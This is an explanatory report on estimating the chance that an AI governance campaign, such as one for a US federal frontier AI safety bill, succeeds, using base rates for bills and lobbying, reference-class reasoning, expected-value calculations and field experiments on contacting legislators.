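# Estimating the Chance That an AI Governance Intervention Succeeds, and What Tiny Chances Mean for Expected Value

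## What "success" means and how its probability is put together

An AI governance intervention is a deliberate effort to change how artificial intelligence is governed, such as a bill, a treaty proposal, a lobbying campaign, or a grant that pays for one of these. The people who fund and run these efforts usually can't promise results. Many of them argue instead that a small chance of success, multiplied by very large stakes (in the extreme case, human extinction), gives a higher expected value than safer uses of the money. The strength of this argument depends on how they define success and how they estimate its probability.

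A hypothetical US donor has $500,000 to give in December 2026, and a campaign for a federal frontier AI safety law has asked for funding. Frontier models are the most capable ones, and laws aimed at them typically make developers publish safety plans, report incidents or submit to audits. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats after the November midterms. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate and the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, anticipates frontier safety bills but calls the scope and timing of any laws uncertain. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their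 sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes an uphill battle, with a president who resists anything that might hinder the industry.

The donor wants to know whether the campaign will succeed. That could mean several things.

### From a bill to a smaller risk

The most obvious meaning of success is *adoption*, which means that the policy formally becomes law. An advantage of this definition is that anyone can check the outcome afterwards. But adoption itself depends on several events. Utah's HB 286 would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. Anyone who had based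 the odds on the committee vote would have set them far too high. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the sponsor plans to bring the bill back next session, so a chance of adoption means little without a deadline.

After a law passes, someone still has to carry it out. *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975), an early paper on the subject, treats implementation as a separate phase that begins only once a legislature has passed the law and committed the funds. An agency may lack staff, a court may block the rules, or another government may intervene. For example, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, would bar states from imposing duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which is most of what Utah's HB 286 contained. Utah could therefore have enacted its bill and still ended up with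 very little of it in force, although one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors has since circulated a version that would let more protective state laws stand.

The *effect* is the share of the targeted risk that the policy removes once agencies carry it out. Two House members released a draft federal framework in June 2026, and a safety group objected that it did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). If the group was right, Congress could pass the draft and regulators could fully enforce it while barely reducing the risk. The effect can also be negative. A weak federal law that displaces stronger state laws might leave people less safe than no federal law would, so the donor needs to estimate the net effect.

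The last reading, and the one that matters for the decision, is the *difference made*, which is the change in the probability of the bad outcome that the intervention causes. Animal Ask's *The challenges with measuring the impact of lobbying* (2022), a report by a group that researches campaign strategy for animal advocates, splits policy success into a baseline rate (how often such a policy would pass without extra effort) and the impact of lobbying on top of it. The difference between winning and having an impact is clearest when lobbyists defend existing law, which tends to survive whatever anyone does. Those lobbyists can win nearly every time without affecting the outcome.

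### The formula

These distinctions combine into one formula:

> **difference made** = (chance of adoption with the effort − chance of adoption without it) × chance that the policy is carried out × share of the risk removed × baseline risk

The baseline risk is the probability of the bad outcome if nobody makes the intervention. (Strictly, the last factor should be the risk in a world without the policy, which is slightly higher because the policy might pass without the intervention. In the example that follows, the difference is under 2% of the figure.) Each factor is conditional on the earlier ones. For example, the chance that agencies carry out the law assumes that it has passed, and that chance can be much lower for a law that passed narrowly with no enforcement budget than for one with broad support.

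The numbers below are invented and chosen to be round. The campaign has a budget of $25 million, and the donor's $500,000 is 2% of it.

| Step | Invented value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption with the campaign | 30% | 0.3 |
| Subtract the chance of adoption without it | 20% | 0.1 |
| Chance that agencies carry the law out | 50% | 0.05 |
| Share of the risk the law removes | 10% | 0.005 |
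| Baseline risk | 10% | 0.0005 |
| Donor's share of the campaign | 2% | 0.00001 |

The whole campaign lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 2,000, and the donor's part of that is 1 in 100,000. The final row applies the same formula to the gift instead of the campaign. Two percent of a ten-point rise is 0.2 points, so the donor raises the chance of adoption from 29.8% to 30%.

The result is very small even though none of these inputs looks unreasonable. If anything, ten percentage points is a generous estimate of the campaign's effect on a major federal bill.

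The chance of success is small partly because many conditions must all hold. Even a donor who claimed full credit for any law that passed would have to multiply 30% by 50% by 10% by 10%, which comes to about 1 in 670. The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky did a similar calculation for a federal programme. They modelled it as a series of approvals, multiplied the chances, and got a product so low that any programme's success seemed paradoxical. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, re-examined the model and concluded that the result depended on the model's assumptions and that the probabilities had no empirical basis.

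One of those assumptions was independence, which can greatly affect the estimate. Suppose a bill faces five hurdles and has an 80% chance at each. If the hurdles are independent, it has a 33% chance of clearing all five. But a coalition strong enough to clear the first will probably clear the others too. If the chance at each later hurdle is 95%, given success so far, the total is 65%. Splitting the process into more steps without raising the chance at each one can also make a policy look hopeless. A long list of conditions is a reason to expect a fairly low probability, but not an arbitrarily low one.

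The subtraction in the second row also matters. The law might have passed anyway, and with these numbers two-thirds of the apparent chance of success belongs to worlds where the campaign was unnecessary. Someone who used the 30% figure on its own would overstate the difference made threefold. (There is a complication here. A campaign may get the same law passed two years sooner, or with stronger audits in it. The subtraction misses that benefit unless "the policy" means the particular version the campaign wants, by a particular date.)

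One donor also supplies only a small part of the effort, which in the example divides the probability by 50. The resulting 2% is invented, but it is not too low by the standards of recent AI politics. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reported that the largest disclosed individual donor to Public First Action, a network of political groups that favours stricter AI rules, had given $500,000. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had given the network $20 million. On the other side, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by tech investors, planned to spend up to $125 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

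Giving 2% of a campaign's money may not produce 2% of its effect, because a bill needs a set number of votes to pass. Most gifts of this size change no outcome, but occasionally one gets a bill passed that would otherwise have failed. A donor who can't tell which situation they are in might reasonably average over both, and the proportional share roughly approximates that average. It will be too high if the campaign has already funded its most useful work, or if another donor would have filled the gap. It will be too low for early money that the campaign needs in order to exist. Similarly, one of fifty equally useful employees does 2% of the work, but adds less than 2% of the effect if the campaign could have hired someone nearly as good.

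### Why a high baseline risk is not enough

A higher estimate of the danger from AI raises the donor's difference made, but only up to a limit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, according to the Associated Press. Using 25% in the baseline row instead of 10% raises the donor's difference made from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 40,000. If catastrophe were certain, it would reach its maximum of 1 in 10,000, because the baseline risk is a probability and can't exceed one.

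A high baseline risk therefore strengthens the donor's case proportionally, but it doesn't change the chance of adoption, the quality of enforcement or the donor's share of the campaign. This is why Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, looks at the chance of making a difference rather than the baseline risk when asking whether tiny probabilities of vast payoffs are driving people's decisions. The intervention may also have a smaller effect when the baseline risk is high. If the risk is high because nobody knows how to build safe systems, a law that makes developers publish their safety plans probably removes less of it than it would if the methods existed and companies were skipping them.

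### Expected value

The donor can compare the gift with other uses of the money by *expected value*, the standard tool for weighing chances against stakes. To calculate it, the donor multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Taking it means staying dry but having to carry it, which is worth 5 whatever the weather, so this option has an expected value of 5. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, which gives an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking the umbrella is the better choice.

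The same article then changes the values without changing their order: 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet, 8 for dry and free. Taking the umbrella now scores 4, and leaving it scores 4.4. The advice flips although nobody's ranking of the outcomes has changed. It isn't enough, then, to know that a catastrophe is worse than anything else on the list. The calculation needs to know how much worse. (The article works with expected *utility*, where the values measure strength of preference. A donor who simply counts lives can use lives.)

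Suppose the donor's other option is a health charity that will certainly save 100 lives with the $500,000, and suppose the AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. Both figures are again illustrative. The charity's expected value is 100 lives. The expected value of the campaign gift is 8 billion × 1/100,000, or 80,000 lives, which is 800 times as many.

But the conclusion depends on a number nobody has measured. If the true difference made is 1 in 100 million, the gift is worth 80 expected lives and the charity is the better choice. Being ten times too optimistic about each of three factors is enough to cause an error that large. Intuition doesn't help, because 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 million both feel like "almost no chance".

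### Frequency and degree of belief

Some people would object at an earlier step, saying that no one can estimate something like "a 30% chance that this bill passes." This dispute is partly about politics and partly about what "chance" means.

On one reading, a probability is a *frequency*. In the simplest version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), the probability of an attribute in a finite class of cases is the proportion of cases that have it. If 3 of 100 comparable bills became law, the probability is 3%. This makes probabilities easy to check, but it handles one-off events badly. If a coin is tossed only once, its frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, even if the coin is fair. The article also describes the 2020 presidential election as unrepeatable in a strong sense, and a particular bill in a particular Congress seems much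 the same. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, accepted this limitation and held that a single person's probability of death has no meaning. We could instead use the success rate for a class of similar bills, but every bill belongs to many classes with different success rates, and the frequency theory gives no rule for choosing among them.

On the other reading, a probability is a *degree of belief*, meaning how confident a person is, or ought to be given the evidence. This reading works for one-off events. The classic way to define a degree of belief is with bets. Someone has a degree of belief of 30% that the law will pass if 30 cents is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it does. The worry is that the number might be anything, though the rules of probability set some limits. A person who is 30% confident that the law will pass and 80% confident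 that it won't would pay $1.10 for a pair of tickets that together return exactly $1, losing 10 cents whatever happens. Avoiding certain losses like this requires obeying the rules of probability, but a person can obey them all and still hold beliefs that are wildly out of line with the world.

Expected-value reasoning usually treats probabilities as degrees of belief, though the mathematics doesn't require it. So a sceptic who says there is no fact about the bill's chance of success and a donor who estimates that chance anyway may mean different things by "chance". The sceptic is right that no frequency exists for this bill, but the donor doesn't need one, only a degree of belief and some reason to trust it.

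The usual reason to trust a forecaster's probability is *calibration*, meaning how closely past forecasts match observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives 30% to many different bills and about 30% of them pass, that record is evidence for the next 30%. Forecasters can build such a record for adoption, because outcomes are known within a few years. It is much harder to build one for the chance of adoption *without* the campaign, since no one can observe the same bill both with and without it. No such record can be built for the baseline risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Nor could anyone check the product of these factors directly, because events with a true chance of 1 in 100,000 happen about once in 100,000 forecasts, and an observer can't record the difference a gift made. Any support for the final number must therefore come from evidence for each factor separately.

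## Counts of past bills, lobbying campaigns and treaties

Adoption has the most evidence of any factor in the formula, because legislatures keep records of the bills that failed as well as the ones that passed. Forecasters usually start with a *base rate*, which is how often something happened in a chosen set of past cases, called the *reference class*. For a federal frontier AI safety law, the most obvious reference class is every bill introduced in Congress.

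### Bills in Congress

About 5% of the bills introduced since 1999 had passed, according to an analysis by POPVOX (2011), an online service for commenting on legislation. A proper success rate requires a finished Congress, because a bill can still pass until its two-year Congress ends. Counts from an unfinished Congress can give a much lower figure. The Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) lists 5,069 bills introduced between January 3 and August 31, 2026, and 34 public laws, which is 0.7%. That isn't a success rate, because some of the 34 laws began as bills in 2025 and many of the 5,069 bills were still pending in August.

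Most bills fail early. On average, 9.4% get through committee, according to Time. Brookings' *House Workload, 80th-113th Congresses, 1947-2014* (2017) reports that the House passed 8.2% of bills in 2011–12, 11.3% in 2013–14 and 13.5% in 2015–16. But Volden and Wiseman (2024) found that the vast majority of House bills that emerge from a Senate committee become law, either alone or as part of another bill.

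If 9.4% of bills get through committee and 5% become law, then roughly half of the bills that get through committee become law. This estimate is crude because the two averages cover different years and party leaders sometimes bring a bill to the floor without a committee vote. It also depends on when the bills are counted. Partway through the 2013–14 Congress, Time reported that 9.9% of bills had passed committee and 1.37% had become law, which would make the figure 14%.

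The 5% rate is probably too low for a bill with a serious campaign behind it. Members introduce many bills to make a point, without expecting them to pass, and these lower the average.

Counting laws by their titles also misses many successes, because Congress often folds the text of one bill into another, particularly into large bills that it must pass. The Fulcrum, a politics news site, counted 196 bills enacted in 2025 when it included those folded into other bills, compared with 61 by the usual method. (The National Archives' *119th Congress* lists 72 public laws for the same session, including several that the president signed in January 2026.) Volden, Wiseman and colleagues, in *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, traced embedded bills over 30 years and found that more bills now become law inside other measures than on their own. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective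 Than We Thought*, reported that more Senate bills became law as parts of House laws than separately.

A campaign could lose its bill and still get most of what it wanted through another one, such as the annual defence bill. The donor should decide beforehand how much of the original text has to survive for this to count as adoption. Otherwise the campaign could claim success even if only a single reporting requirement passed.

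### What happened to 98 lobbied issues

A donor who funds a campaign may care less about the average bill than about the average issue that lobbyists work on. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) provide the best evidence on these issues in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They sampled organisations from federal lobbying disclosure reports, giving more weight to those that filed more reports, and asked a lobbyist at each which federal issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, ranging from Medicaid payments for clinical social workers to trade relations with China. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

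Asking lobbyists for their most recent issue kept them from favoring famous fights and wins, which would have made lobbying look more eventful than it is. Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues, members of the same team, later described the study as the largest of its kind and the only one to use randomly selected issues.

| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 | 58 |
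| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Policy therefore changed on 31% of the issues within two years and on 41% within four, and the changes were usually large. These rates are much higher than 5%, but the figures measure different things. Policy could change without a bill passing, as when Congress dropped a provision on generic AIDS drugs for Africa from a trade bill and President Clinton put it into effect by executive order. A change in policy also didn't mean that a particular campaign had won, because on 22 of the issues several sides worked against each other for different changes. For both reasons, 31% is too high as an estimate of the chance that a given bill becomes law in two years.

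Lobbying also tended to go on for a long time. On 62 of the 98 issues, it had begun before the researchers' first two-year period and continued after it. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, suggested that a longer study might have found a success rate above 50%. That's possible, but a longer period also gives policies more time to change for reasons unrelated to the campaign. A donor who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years would also value a law passed in 2028 more than one passed in 2036.

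The president's position made a large difference. Significant change followed within two years on seven of the 12 issues where the administration actively opposed existing policy, but on only one of the 18 where it defended existing policy. Within four years, that one had risen to three. In a statistical model that held other factors constant, a side seeking change had a 24% chance of getting at least a modest change within two years when the administration wasn't defending existing policy, and a 6% chance when it was. With a president who resists anything that might hinder the AI industry, the donor's campaign would be in the 6% group.

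### Whether money wins

The donor also needs to know how much more funding improves a campaign's chances. Baumgartner and colleagues found that the side of an issue that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted 52% of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so 47% of the time. Across the eight kinds of resource they tested, including members and friends in government, the side with the most won between 45% and 56% of the time. None of these results was statistically significant.

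Lobbying money can affect outcomes even if a group's wealth correlates only weakly with its success. When one side of an issue had large resources, the other side usually did too (the correlation was about 0.4). If two opponents each triple their spending, their odds may not change, but either would hurt its chances by stopping. Coalitions also mixed rich and poor groups. In the campaign on the federal telephone tax, phone companies paid for everything and consumer groups represented it in public. Everyone on a side gets the same outcome, so mixing rich and poor groups weakens any correlation between an individual group's wealth and its success.

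Large imbalances in resources were rare, but money seemed to matter more where they existed. On 12 issues the side seeking change was much richer than its opponents, and policy changed on five of them. On seven issues the defenders of existing policy were much richer, and policy stayed the same on six. In the statistical model, a side seeking change had a 17% chance of success within two years if its resource advantage was at the 20th percentile and 32% if it was at the 80th. After four years, the relationship between resources and success was not significant.

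That 15-point gap is the study's closest match to the ten-point rise in the donor's invented example, and it makes ten points look optimistic. The gap is between whole coalitions near opposite ends of the range, and a $25 million campaign may not move its coalition that far in a fight where one side's political fund plans to spend up to $125 million. The gap is also only an association. Money may flow to campaigns that were going to win anyway, so the 15 points may overstate what spending achieved.

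Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the 98-issue study with work by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who compared policy outcomes with what richer and average Americans wanted and found that the richer group had far more influence. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Baumgartner and colleagues point out that existing policy already reflects the lobbying of earlier decades. Wealthy groups may have won most of what they wanted before the study began, and then had no special advantage in later disputes.

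Animal Ask searched the whole literature for a general success rate for lobbying but learned very little. Among more than 4,000 search results, it found 16 papers that estimated how often lobbying succeeds. Fourteen were observational, and their estimates clustered strangely close to 50%. Animal Ask tentatively suggested that this is because most issues have a winning side and a losing side. If researchers record one success and one failure for each issue, they'll get about 50% however effective lobbying is.

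The other two papers were experiments, and one had no control group. Only the other, a study of one bill in one state, could separate the effect of lobbying from what would have happened anyway. Animal Ask advised against using the published success rates in models of lobbying campaigns, and quoted an earlier review that gave similar advice. It also noted that lobbyists' ratings of their own success are higher than objective measures, so a campaign's account of its past wins isn't a good substitute for those rates.

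### Treaties

The best-known count for international agreements concerns a different factor, the effects of treaties after countries have agreed to them. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 224 studies, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues concluded that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. For the other treaties, an enforcement mechanism was the only design choice that looked likely to help.

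In the formula, this evidence helps estimate the chance that governments carry out a policy and the share of the risk the policy removes. It can't be used to estimate the chance of adoption, because the analysis included only existing treaties. A base rate for adoption would also require a list of proposed treaties that were never adopted, and there is no international equivalent of the register of bills in Congress.

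A treaty limiting the development of dangerous AI systems would probably have more in common with arms control than with a trade agreement, so the general finding that treaties have mostly failed is evidence against its success. But that finding doesn't give the probability that the next treaty will fail, because treaties differ in what they demand, and a study can miss a real effect when nobody knows what countries would have done otherwise. The finding is a better reason to ask how an AI treaty would be enforced than to multiply its value by a fixed fraction.

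### One bill, several base rates

Suppose that a senator introduces the frontier AI safety bill in 2027 and it gets through its first committee. The donor wants the chance that it becomes law before that Congress ends. The bill belongs to several classes at once:

| Reference class | Past cases | Implied chance |
|---|---|---|
| All bills introduced | about 5 in 100 became law | 5% |
| Bills that got through committee | about 5 in 9.4 became law | about 50% |
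| Issues with active lobbying | policy changed on 30 of 98 in two years | 31% |
| Lobbied issues where the administration defended existing policy | significant change on 1 of 18 in two years | 6% |
| Federal frontier AI safety bills | none has become law | 0% |

Every description of the bill in the table is accurate, yet the resulting estimates range from 0% to about 50%. Even without the zero, they differ by a factor of ten, and the formula's result changes in the same proportion. Using the donor's other invented figures, a person who claimed full credit for the law would estimate the reduction in catastrophe risk at 1 in 4,000 from the success rate of all bills, and at 1 in 400 from the rate for bills that got past committee.

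The estimate would change again if the bill reached the president. Between January and August 2026, 34 public bills became law and the president vetoed none, which suggests a 100% chance of becoming law. But Congress has little reason to spend time on a bill that the president has promised to veto, so most bills that reach him are ones he is willing to sign. A bill he opposes would be unusual among them. Similarly, California's governor signs most of the bills that reach him, but in 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a prominent frontier AI safety bill.

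The 0% is misleading for a different reason. Every kind of law has a record of no successes until the first one passes. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this problem by estimating the chance of success as (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2). The rule follows from treating every possible success rate as equally likely before seeing any cases. After five failures it gives 1 in 7, or 14%, and after fifty it gives 1 in 52, or about 2%. But the donor still has to choose a class, because whether there have been five attempts or fifty depends on what counts as a frontier AI safety bill and whether a reintroduced bill counts twice.

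Using the narrowest class that the bill belongs to can improve the estimate a great deal. In a pilot study of animal-welfare bills in two Australian parliaments, Animal Ask found that every government bill had passed and every private member's bill had failed, so a combined success rate would have been wrong for both groups. But narrow classes contain few cases. A result of 1 in 18 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 27% (the standard 95% confidence interval). And if the donor keeps adding details, the class eventually contains only the bill being assessed.

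The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the reference class problem also affects people who don't think probabilities are frequencies. Someone who defines probability as the degree to which the evidence supports a claim still has to say which evidence, and the bill's committee vote supports a different number from the president's opposition. If they instead define probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, the answer depends on how they describe the set-up.

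Treating probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't solve the problem, because consistency alone permits 2% confidence as readily as 90% and so gives the donor no guidance. A rule that beliefs should match known frequencies would have to specify which frequencies. Hájek proposed treating conditional probabilities as basic. The probability that the bill passes given that it has cleared committee can differ from the probability that it passes given that the president opposes it, without contradiction. This removes the logical puzzle, but the donor still has to choose which probability to act on.

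Forecasters use several reference classes and then adjust for what is unusual about the case. The donor can drop the 5% figure, because most of the bills behind it died in committee and this one didn't. The donor can then adjust for the president's position. In the 98-issue study, the administration's opposition lowered the modelled chance of change from 24% to 6%. The odds fell from about 0.32 to 0.064, a factor of about five.

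The 50% chance for bills past committee is odds of 1 to 1. Dividing the odds by five gives 1 to 5, a chance of 17%. The same adjustment lowers the 31% chance for lobbied issues to 8%. The 8% figure includes some of the president's opposition twice, because the 98 issues already include 18 where the administration defended existing policy. The 17% figure may be too high, because a Democratic committee under a Republican president will approve more bills that he dislikes than the average committee does.

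A reasonable donor might settle on an estimate near 10%, then check whether the decision would change at 5% or 20%. Someone else could defend different adjustments, but the two would now disagree by a factor of two or three, and over specifics such as how firmly the president opposes the bill. Neither would have grounds to put the chance of adoption as low as one in a million.

### What the counts leave out

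These rates come only from campaigns that people chose to run, and Animal Ask notes that groups are more likely to lobby when they expect to succeed. The rates may therefore be too high for a proposal that earlier campaigners considered and rejected. AI proposals with little precedent are especially likely to have been passed over in this way. Researchers have also concentrated on controversial national issues, where organised opponents make success harder, so the rates may be too low for an obscure technical amendment.

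The donor also can't learn from the counts what happens when a campaign grows. Baumgartner and colleagues found that a strong push for change tends to bring out strong opponents, and that defenders of existing policy may not mobilise until a proposal has some chance of passing. A small AI safety campaign might therefore face little resistance until its bill clears committee, and much more afterwards. In that case, the bill's early progress would be a poor guide to its later chances, and part of any extra money would be spent countering opposition that the spending itself provoked.

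The past may also be a poor guide to AI policy. Most of the lobbying in the 98-issue study concerned existing programmes that already had agencies and interest groups attached, whereas a frontier AI law would mostly create new duties for a young industry. Congress now folds far more bills into larger packages than it used to, and the share of bills that the House passed rose by more than half between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Views about AI could shift faster than that after a serious accident or a change of president.

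The donor could give recent cases more weight, but there are few of them, and the president's opposition or a single election may have affected them all. Ten AI bills that failed under the same president are therefore closer to one piece of evidence, about that president, than to ten independent ones.

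## Field experiments on influencing legislators

Counts of bills and lobbying campaigns can't show how many votes a campaign changed, because lobbyists may choose to contact legislators who already lean their way. If those legislators vote yes, nobody can tell how many would have done so anyway. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which legislators the campaign contacts.

Suppose a campaign randomly chooses 50 of 100 legislators and arranges phone calls to them. Of the 50 called, 35 (70%) vote for the bill, compared with 29 (58%) of the other 50. Friendly and hostile legislators were equally likely to be called, so the 12-point gap estimates the effect of the calls. This is the same subtraction as in the formula, but applied to individual votes rather than to whether the bill passes.

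Luck can still produce a gap, because the draw may put more of the bill's supporters in the group that gets calls. In this example the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +31 points, so the calls might have done nothing. State legislatures have few members, which limits what any experiment on them can establish.

### Emails and calls from constituents

In 2009, Daniel Bergan, a political scientist at Michigan State University, published the first of two experiments on messages from constituents. He worked with the American Cancer Society on its campaign for a smoke-free workplace bill in New Hampshire. As he explains in Bridge Michigan's *Want tougher gun laws?*, he randomly assigned which legislators would be targeted by an email campaign that encouraged real constituents to write to them.

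The targeted legislators received only about three emails each, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. Even three emails may have some influence, because each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people. The post gives the effect as 20 percentage points in its text and table but as 12 points in a footnote. The footnote may be a slip, since 12 is also the result of the later Michigan study, but it would be unwise to rely on the higher number. The paper's own conclusion, which the campaign group Better Democracy NZ reproduced in *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), describes the effect as substantial and suggests that phone calls might work better.

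Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, tested phone calls during a 2011 campaign for a bill that would require Michigan's public schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm called constituents, read them a short description of the bill and offered to connect them immediately to their legislator's office. Legislators were assigned to receive 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks, or none if they were in the control group. To make the groups alike, the researchers sorted legislators by party, chamber, past support for anti-bullying bills and other traits before randomly assigning them. They then checked the groups and found no significant differences.

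On the final vote, the targeted legislators were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. *Writing Your Representatives* reports statistically significant results for both experiments. But Michigan has only 148 state legislators, and with so few people to compare, the true effect could easily be 6 points or 18.

Extra calls made no detectable difference. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely on most issues that a handful of calls is enough. The effect didn't differ reliably by the legislator's party or gender, or by how competitive the district was.

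Another experiment helps explain why calls might work. In *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals in 2008 and gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. So some legislators seem willing to follow local opinion when they know what it is. Local opinion has less influence on issues where legislators' own views are firm. Matsusaka (2025) examined 4,192 votes by state legislators and found that ideology explained most of them and constituent opinion was secondary.

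Legislators also talk to each other. If a Michigan legislator who got calls persuaded a colleague who got none, the colleague's vote would raise support in the control group, and the 12 points would understate the calls' effect. *Considering Network Effects in the Design and Analysis of Field Experiments* (Phadke and Desmarais, 2021) addresses this problem.

### Briefings from lobbyists

A campaign for a frontier AI law would probably also hire lobbyists, and the experimental evidence on lobbying is less encouraging. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. In each experiment, a lobbyist gave information about pending legislation to randomly chosen legislators. The three lobbyists who took part were a disabled veteran who lobbied as a citizen, a private college's in-house lobbyist and the president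 of a trade association for colleges.

| Experiment | Legislators | What the lobbyist did | Measure of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | Met legislators to brief them on four of 16 veterans' bills | Cosponsoring a bill |
| 2 | 210 | Emailed a one-page report on a college funding programme | Tweeting support |
| 3 | 206 | Repeated experiment 2 a year later, by email and post | Tweeting support |
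| 4 | 196 | Emailed forecasts of colleges' economic benefits | Tweeting support |

None of the experiments found a significant effect. In the first three, legislators assigned to receive the lobbyist's information were 1 to 3 percentage points less likely to support the legislation than the control group. In the fourth, nobody in either group tweeted. In the second and third, the lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet but sent the report only to some. Sending it in two successive years didn't help either. Of the legislators chosen both times, 1.2% tweeted support, compared with 2.4% of those never chosen.

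The tweets are weak evidence about votes. A legislator can back a programme without tweeting about it, and when almost nobody tweets, an experiment could easily miss a lobbyist's influence. The first experiment is more informative because a nonpartisan legislative staffer gave the same briefings to other legislators for comparison. Their rate of cosponsorship rose by about 4 points after the researchers adjusted for differences between the bills. The raw gap was over 10 points, but the staffer had by chance been assigned more than his share of two popular bills. The information could therefore change what legislators did, but apparently not when it came from the advocate, though only 24 legislators were assigned to him.

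Camp and colleagues also point out that the lobbyists arrived after the bills were largely written. Lobbyists may have more influence over what goes into a bill, or over the few people who decide whether it moves forward. The paper cites other experiments in which some forms of lobbying worked and others didn't. In one, phone calls from an interest group's staffer had no effect on state legislators, though there was some evidence that calls from constituents had an effect. In another, lobbying legislative staff raised legislators' public support by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner.

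Another reason to distrust large effects in this field is that party pressure, media coverage, lobbyists and constituents can't all have large, consistent and independent effects on the same votes. Camp and colleagues offer this as one explanation for finding no effect. It applies equally to the 12-point effect in Michigan, which may be real for that bill and still be far too high an estimate for most others.

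### Turning votes into a price

*Writing Your Representatives* uses the New Hampshire and Michigan results to estimate what it would cost to pass an AI law. The core of the model is a product of three numbers:

> **chance of changing the outcome, per message** = percentage change in votes per message × number of legislators × chance that each 1% change in votes flips the outcome

The first number comes from the experiments. In Michigan, 22 calls produced a 12-point effect, or about 0.55 points per call. To be conservative, the author uses smaller effects than the studies reported. The second number accounts for how many people vote. The third is the proportion of past outcomes that would have flipped if the votes had shifted by a given number of points, which the author estimated from congressional records.

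That third number matters because an extra vote changes the outcome only when it is *pivotal*, meaning that the bill would have failed without it. Suppose a bill needs 51 votes in a chamber of 101 members, and an observer gives each total from 41 to 60 a 5% chance. One extra vote changes the outcome only if the bill would otherwise have had exactly 50 votes, which has a 5% chance. Three extra votes change the outcome if the bill would otherwise have had 48, 49 or 50, which has a 15% chance. If a phone call has a 1% chance of winning one extra vote, its chance of changing the outcome is 1% × 5%, or 1 in 2,000.

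The chance depends heavily on how close the vote is likely to be. If an observer expects between 75 and 94 votes in favour, even ten extra votes have no chance of changing the outcome.

The Michigan House has passed anti-bullying bills by both wide and narrow margins. In November 2011 it passed one by 88 votes to 18, according to Talking Points Memo's *Michigan House Passes Anti-Bullying Bill* (2011). Losing 12% of the 106 votes cast would have left that bill with about 75, still a large majority. *2007 House Bill 4162* (2007) records an earlier attempt, with 59 votes in favour and 50 against, which would have failed if five supporters had switched sides.

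The post's estimate for Congress scales up the state estimate by population and then doubles it, on the grounds that Congress is more prominent and probably gets more messages per person. The US has about 34 times as many people as Michigan, so these two steps should multiply the number of messages by about 68. The published results differ by a factor of about 130, so the full model must contain another adjustment that the post's outline omits.

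| Legislature | Messages to change one outcome | Cost to change one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 17,000 (6,200 to 130,000) | $440,000 ($31,000 to $3.8 million) |
| California | not given | $3.1 million ($220,000 to $27 million) |
| US Congress | 2.2 million (810,000 to 17 million) | $58 million ($4 million to $500 million) |

The main figures are medians, and the ranges are the author's 90% intervals. The post's claim that 19,000 messages would give a 1% chance of changing a vote in Congress is based on the mean estimate, 1.9 million messages, rather than the median.

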